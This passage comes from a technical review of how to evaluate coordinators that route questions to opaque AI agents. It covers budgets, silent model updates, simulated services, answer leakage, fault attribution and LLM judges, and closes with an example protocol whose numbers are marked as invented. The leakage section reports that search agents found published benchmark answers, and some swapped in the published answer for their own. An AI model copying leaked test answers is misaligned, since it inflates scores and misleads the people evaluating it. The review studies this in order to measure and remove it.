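Limits on reply length can change the size of a coordinator's lead. Nielsen and colleagues' Conductor led the best single agent by 9.6 points on the three tests unlike its training tasks when every model had to keep its replies short, and by 4.3 points without that limit. The Conductor makes about three calls per question, so a limit on each reply restricts it less than it restricts a single agent. Most of the 9.6-point lead comes from AIME 2025, where a 20-point lead amounts to six questions.

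The best remedy is to measure each system at several levels of spending. Su and colleagues limited coordinators to 10, 20, 50 or 100 turns on Humanity's Last Exam and plotted score against cost. All scored higher with more turns, and Orchestrator-8B outscored the three larger models in the comparison at the same cost.

A further comparison can help separate the choice of agents from the wording of the calls. Nielsen and colleagues trained a second Conductor with three billion parameters instead of seven. By the end of training, both versions called the agents in the same proportions, but the larger one scored higher on programming problems, which the researchers attribute to better instructions. The two versions may still have sent different questions to each agent, so some of the difference could come from the choice of agents.

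### Agents that change

Comparing two runs is misleading if the agent changes between them. Blankenstein and colleagues discovered the silent DeepSeek update mentioned earlier because they had repeated their experiment and noticed that the model's choices varied unusually widely between runs. With a single run, they might have mistaken the update's effect for a property of the model.

A researcher can request a fixed version, if the provider offers one, and can alternate between the systems under test so that an update affects all of them. Neither precaution helps when a service disappears. Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) found in *StableToolBench* that only 44.4% of calls to the web services in ToolBench still worked. When they repeated some of ToolBench's published experiments, every method scored lower than before.

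Their replacement first searches a store of about 165,000 recorded replies for a reply to the same call. If it finds none, it tries the real service. If that fails too, GPT-4 Turbo writes a reply from the service's documentation and up to five recorded examples. With this replacement, scores stayed nearly constant even when the researchers switched off half of the working services.

The drawback is that a simulated reply only has to be plausible. When asked about today's weather, a simulator can return any reasonable temperature. This is enough to test whether a coordinator can write a valid call, but it cannot teach the coordinator which of two weather services is more accurate. A simulator that works from documentation also lacks the undocumented behaviour that makes an agent opaque.

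In *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter simulator on about 95,000 calls and replies from more than 7,400 services. In their tests, coordinators scored about as well with this simulator as with the real services, and much lower when GPT-4o was the simulator. The trained simulator's replies scored 74 to 86 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences, for services in its training data, but only 36 for successful calls to unfamiliar services.

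This simulator is still too reliable for studying opaque agents. Its developers removed training examples in which a service's reply did not match its documentation, and they did not simulate lost connections. In their updated benchmark, a method that can go back and try another route gained less than they expected, probably because fewer calls failed.

A fixed collection of documents avoids invented replies. For *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) took 830 questions from BrowseComp, a test of hard-to-find facts, and built a collection of 100,195 web pages to go with them. Fourteen students spent more than 400 hours checking that the pages contained the evidence for each answer. Hallinan and colleagues divided this collection among their nine anonymous search tools. Because the pages never change, a researcher can also swap the search engine and keep everything else the same.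 The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Coordinator | No search | Keyword search | Neural search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.2 | 55.9 | 70.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5 | 19.0 | 28.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.7 | 14.3 | 36.8 |

Gemini beats Claude with the keyword engine but loses to it with the neural one. A ranking of coordinators on a live search service could therefore reverse when the provider improves the service, even if the coordinators stay the same.

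BrowseComp-Plus gives up some realism too. It has only text, without interactive pages or video, and far fewer distracting pages than the web. The researchers dropped questions whose evidence they could not retrieve or confirm. OpenAI's o3 proposed the first set of evidence pages, so the set may favour pages that similar models find easily. The standard set-up shows a coordinator only the beginning of each page. When GPT-4.1 could open whole pages, its score rose from 35.4% to 43.6%.

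### Answers that leak

A search agent may find the questions and answers of the test it is taking, because researchers often publish them on Hugging Face, a website for sharing datasets and models. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, checked which pages three of Perplexity's search agents had retrieved. The agents found copies with answers for about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, 1% of those in SimpleQA, and 2% to 4% of those in GPQA. In some logs, an agent replaced its own answer with the published one.

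When the researchers blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. If this means percentage points, the leak added roughly half a point (0.034 × 15) to the total score on Humanity's Last Exam. That is small, but leading models are sometimes only a point or two apart. Blocking the site also gives better evidence than comparing affected questions with the rest, because the two groups may differ in difficulty. On GPQA, that comparison showed no benefit from the leaks, but blocking showed one for the Deep Research agent.

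Hugging Face is probably not the only source of leaked answers. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA also fell when the agents could use only pages from before each test's release. Some newer pages may contain useful information rather than copied answers, so the drop is an upper limit on how much later leaks raised the scores.

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined the content of retrieved pages rather than only matching their addresses. It tested Tongyi DeepResearch, an open search agent, on six sets of medical questions. On MedMCQA, a set drawn from Indian entrance exams, the agent found the published answer to nearly a quarter of the questions. Its provisional answer was right 19% of the time on the turn when it opened a page containing the published answer, and 79% of the time one turn later. The 19% figure is low partly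 because a turn without a provisional answer counts as wrong.

Wang and colleagues report that leaks can inflate performance by up to 4% on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. This matches the gap between the agent's overall score of 24.8% and its score of 20.8% on questions where no suspicious address appeared in the search results. But they detected a leaked answer for only three of the 149 questions, so those leaks can account for at most two points. The two groups of questions may simply differ in difficulty.

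The number of leaks is a poor measure of their effect. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it scored 97% without search and 99% with it, so the leaks could add little. Valyu, an agent that appears to search curated sources, had no leaks on MedQA but a 78% leak rate on PubMedQA, whose questions come from articles in the PubMed database. Cheating is hard to distinguish from good research there, because a user would want the agent to find the right article.

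A model can also remember answers from its training. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) measured this by removing all search tools. According to The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*, MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% of BrowseComp without them, and Kimi K2.6 solved 62% of the benchmark's Chinese counterpart. *LiveBrowseComp* therefore asks about recent facts and keeps replacing its questions.

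Users of an opaque search agent often cannot block sites or read its full search history. Han and colleagues chose Perplexity's agents partly because they offer filters for sites and dates. Without such controls, new questions are the best remedy. But every test discloses its questions to the agent's provider, so even a private test set becomes less private with each use.

### Which agent caused the failure

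When a task fails, the developer wants to know which agent made the decisive mistake and at which step. Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether language models could work this out. They collected failure logs from 127 systems of cooperating agents, and people marked the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success. The best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the exact step in only 14.2%. The models tested were from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

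Their logs contained the agents' messages to one another. With an opaque agent, the log contains only the call and the reply, so the search for a fault has to stop there. In the contract review from the previous section, the company could tell that agent A returned an incomplete list of obligations, but not whether A, B or C had dropped an obligation, because it never saw the calls from A to B or from B to C. Wang and colleagues had the same problem with commercial search agents, which gave them only the final answers, summaries and addresses of the pages visited. They had to check the pages against the questions by hand.

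Without a log, a researcher can test whether a particular reply from the agent caused a failure by replacing it with a correct one, leaving everything before it unchanged, and running the rest of the task again. If the task now succeeds, that reply was probably the problem, although a rerun without the replacement may also succeed. If such reruns succeed 40% of the time, one success with the replacement is weak evidence, but five out of five would happen by chance only about 1% of the time (0.4⁵).

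Chen and colleagues ran a version of this test on a whole benchmark. When they gave GPT-4.1 all the pages with evidence for each question, it answered 93.5% correctly. It had answered 14.6% correctly with the keyword engine, so nearly all its failures there came from not finding the evidence. People confirmed that the pages also contained the answers to the remaining 6.5%, which leaves GPT-4.1's reasoning as the cause of those errors.

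A replacement does not show whether the agent or the coordinator's question was at fault. The researcher can find out by sending the agent a clearer question. Suppose the table agent in the Kill Bill example returns films that Tarantino directed. If it returns the right films when asked "In which films did Quentin Tarantino act?", the coordinator's wording was the problem. If it gives the same wrong list for every wording, the fault lies with the agent or its data. All this requires knowing the correct intermediate reply, which end-task supervision does not provide, so someone has to work it out for at least a sample of failures.

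### Four kinds of generalisation

A coordinator that scores well on new questions may still handle new agents poorly. At least four things can differ from training, and existing tests cover each separately.

| New element | Tests that cover it |
|---|---|
| Tasks | The Conductor's three unfamiliar tests; the chess positions and search questions of Hallinan and colleagues |
| Combinations of known calls | CommaQA's test with new combinations |
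| Descriptions of known agents | The altered descriptions of Blankenstein and colleagues |
| Agents | The replacement models for Orchestrator-8B and E3-Orch; the functions in BFCL-Opaque |

New descriptions are tested least. Blankenstein and colleagues replaced the description of the most popular service in each group with random characters, and about 42% of Gemini's choices changed. This shows how strongly Gemini relies on descriptions, but the experiment did not record whether it completed the task. A fuller test would reword a known agent's description without making it less accurate, then check whether the coordinator still succeeds.

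BFCL-Opaque is the strictest test of new agents, because its hardest version supplies only meaningless function names. But its functions are simple and report many errors. None of these tests covers a new agent with a misleading description.

The comparisons from the start of this section must be repeated for new agents. With basic tools and no coordinator, Claude Opus 4.1, one of Orchestrator-8B's replacement models, scored 19.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, 63.5% on FRAMES and 46.0% on τ²-Bench. Orchestrator-8B with the replacement models scored about ten points higher on FRAMES but less than three points higher on the other two tests. It cost less than half as much as Claude on Humanity's Last Exam and FRAMES.

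If a researcher changes the tasks, descriptions and agents at once, a lower score has no clear cause. It is better to change one at a time, and to run an untrained coordinator under the same conditions. If the trained and untrained coordinators both lose ten points when the agents change, the new agents may just be weaker.

### When the judge is also an agent

Free-text answers rarely match the correct answer word for word, so researchers often have a language model grade them. During Orchestrator-8B's training, GPT-5 graded the answers to ordinary questions and was also one of the agents. Suppose GPT-5 and another agent are each right 70% of the time, but the judge marks a tenth of GPT-5's wrong answers as correct and none of the other agent's. GPT-5 then appears to be right 73% of the time, and training will favour it even though the two agents are equally accurate.

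Su and colleagues do not report such a bias. It is probably small when the judge only compares a name or date with a known answer, and larger when it has to assess a long reply. In *StableToolBench*, GPT-4 Turbo simulated missing services, helped decide which tasks were solvable, graded the replies, and was one of the coordinators under test. Chen and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 and used it as their judge, but it had known answers to compare the replies against.

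A poor judge can distort results even without a conflict. In the original ToolBench, GPT-3.5 decided both whether a task was solvable and whether the coordinator had solved it, and a task it judged unsolvable counted as a pass. When Guo and colleagues ran two methods on the same 200 tasks, GPT-3.5 classed 168 as solvable for the first method and 116 for the second. The first method's pass rate was 33.0% and the second's was 50.5%, even though GPT-3.5 judged that the first had solved 19 tasks and the second only 17.

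A program should grade answers where it can, for example by comparing numbers or running code. For other answers, the judge should be a language model from a company that supplies none of the agents, and people should check a sample of its decisions. A stronger judge still makes mistakes. When people labelled 50 of the ToolBench answers, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with them on 74% and GPT-3.5 on 68%.

### A protocol for three opaque agents

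Suppose a company has trained a coordinator to answer questions about films by using a search engine (A), a table service (B) and another company's language model (C). The numbers below are invented.

1. **Prepare the questions.** The company writes 300 test questions about recent films and keeps them off the web. It uses a separate set for training and for finding the best single agent, which is C.
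2. **Watch for changes.** It records the date, version and full text of every call and reply. At the start and end of the test, it sends each agent the same 50 control questions. If an agent's correct answers fall from 45 to 35, the company repeats the affected runs.
3. **Run the comparisons.** It alternates between the systems so that any update affects them all. For equal spending, C may revise its answer once, which doubles its cost.

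| System | Correct (%) | Cost per question (cents) |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator alone | 12 | 0.1 |
| A alone | 30 | 0.5 |
| B alone | 24 | 0.2 |
| C alone | 60 | 2.3 |
| Random agent | 38 | 1.0 |
| C with equal spending | 64 | 4.6 |
| Untrained coordinator, all agents | 66 | 6.0 |
| Trained coordinator, all agents | 73 | 4.6 |

The random agent's expected score is the average of the three single agents' scores, so it needs no extra runs. The others cost 18.3 cents per question, or about $55 in total.

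4. **Estimate the uncertainty.** Let b be the number of questions that only the trained coordinator gets right, c the number that only the comparison system gets right, and n the number of questions. The lead is (b − c)/n, with a standard error of √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n. Against C with equal spending, suppose b = 57 and c = 30. The lead is 9 points with a standard error of 3.1, so the 95% interval runs from about 3 to 15 points. The coordinator is very probably better, but the size of its lead is uncertain.
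5. **Look for leaks.** The company searches the stored replies for the wording of its questions and finds nine matches, eight of which the coordinator answered correctly. Without these nine questions, its score is 211 out of 291, or 72.5%, so the leaks hardly matter.
6. **Locate the faults.** From the 81 wrong answers, it picks 30 at random and replaces one reply at a time with a correct one, repeating each run several times. Correcting A's reply repairs 14 tasks, B's six and C's three, while no single replacement repairs the other seven. The company then sends A clearer questions to find out whether the search engine or the coordinator's wording is to blame.
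7. **Test generalisation.** In separate runs, it tries new combinations of calls, rewrites the three descriptions without changing their meaning, and replaces B with another table service. The untrained coordinator goes through the same runs.
8. **Check the grading.** A program compares names, dates and numbers. A judge from a fourth company grades the remaining answers without seeing which system wrote them, and a person checks 50 of its decisions.
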